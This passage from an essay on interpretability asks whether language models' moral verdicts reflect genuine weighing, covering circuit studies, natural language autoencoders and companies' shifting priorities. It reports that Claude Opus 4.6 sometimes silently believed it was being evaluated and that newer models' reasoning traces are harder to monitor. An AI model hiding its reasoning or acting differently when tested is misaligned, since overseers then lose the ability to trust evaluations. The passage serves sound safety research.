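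This finding is more encouraging than the XOR result because it shows that the existence of many circuits does not always imply many mechanisms. But copying a token is much simpler than judging a lie, and the study did not test for differences inside individual components.

Others accept that an explanation may not be unique, and ask only that it help people predict and control the model. Google DeepMind's interpretability team moved in this direction in 2025. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes the team's shift from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks to working on specific safety problems. This approach is sensible if the aim is to stop a model from giving dangerous advice. It answers the facsimile problem less well, because Yu and colleagues could control questionnaire answers without learning whether the models weigh anything.

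Deciding whether a model is a facsimile may not require a unique explanation, though. Both of the staircase algorithms that scored 1 take account of both switches. Similarly, if every explanation that survived testing gave consent a role in the verdict, an evaluator could conclude that consent mattered without knowing which explanation was right. This is harder when the surviving explanations differ on what a component represents. If everyone who consents in the test stories also signs a form, a neuron that seems to represent consent may represent signing forms. Evaluators can distinguish the two by adding stories in which people sign under threat or agree without signing anything.

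### How far this reaches the strongest models

The models in these studies are well behind the frontier. Liga and colleagues examined models with at most 14 billion parameters, and the largest model Yu and colleagues steered had 70 billion. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn that the gap between models' abilities and our understanding of how they work may widen as models grow. Outsiders can't intervene inside the leading closed models, so evidence about their internals comes mainly from the companies that built them.

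On December 3, 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team announced a change in priorities (Lindsey 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). Its main aim had been to understand neural networks fully by breaking them down into interpretable parts. This has proved difficult, and the team now concentrates on work that should help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

One reason for the change is that written reasoning may be becoming less informative. According to Lindsey, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has also reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning traces are harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If more of the process that leads to a verdict happens inside the model, tests that edit or read the trace will miss more of it. Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that translate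 internal activity into text, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

One such tool, the natural language autoencoder, uses two language models. The first describes a hidden state in words, and the second tries to reconstruct it from the description. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, point out that this doesn't directly reward faithful descriptions, although the descriptions became more informative during training.

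Anthropic used the tool to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing it. The tool's descriptions suggested that Claude sometimes believed it was being evaluated without saying so, and the researchers supported this with independent methods. In a moral test, a model might recommend honesty partly because it has recognised the test. An evaluator could suppress that recognition and check whether the model still recommends honesty. Researchers can therefore discover that a verdict depends on something morally irrelevant before they understand everything else that produced it.

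Positive findings need more checking. A description such as "the coworker agreed to this" comes from a language model, which might add a plausible detail that the hidden state doesn't contain. Even an accurate description only shows that the information is present. To find out whether the information affects the verdict, the evaluator would still have to change it inside the model and see whether the verdict changes.

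Cammarata is much more optimistic, arguing in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that people can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. On this view, the confusing neurons in early image networks came mostly from ordinary design faults. After improvements to the design of one such network, 99 to 100% of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata presents the general claim as a working hypothesis. If it is right, evaluators could search a frontier model for neurons that respond to consent, without first training a sparse autoencoder, and then test whether changing those neurons changes the model's verdict.
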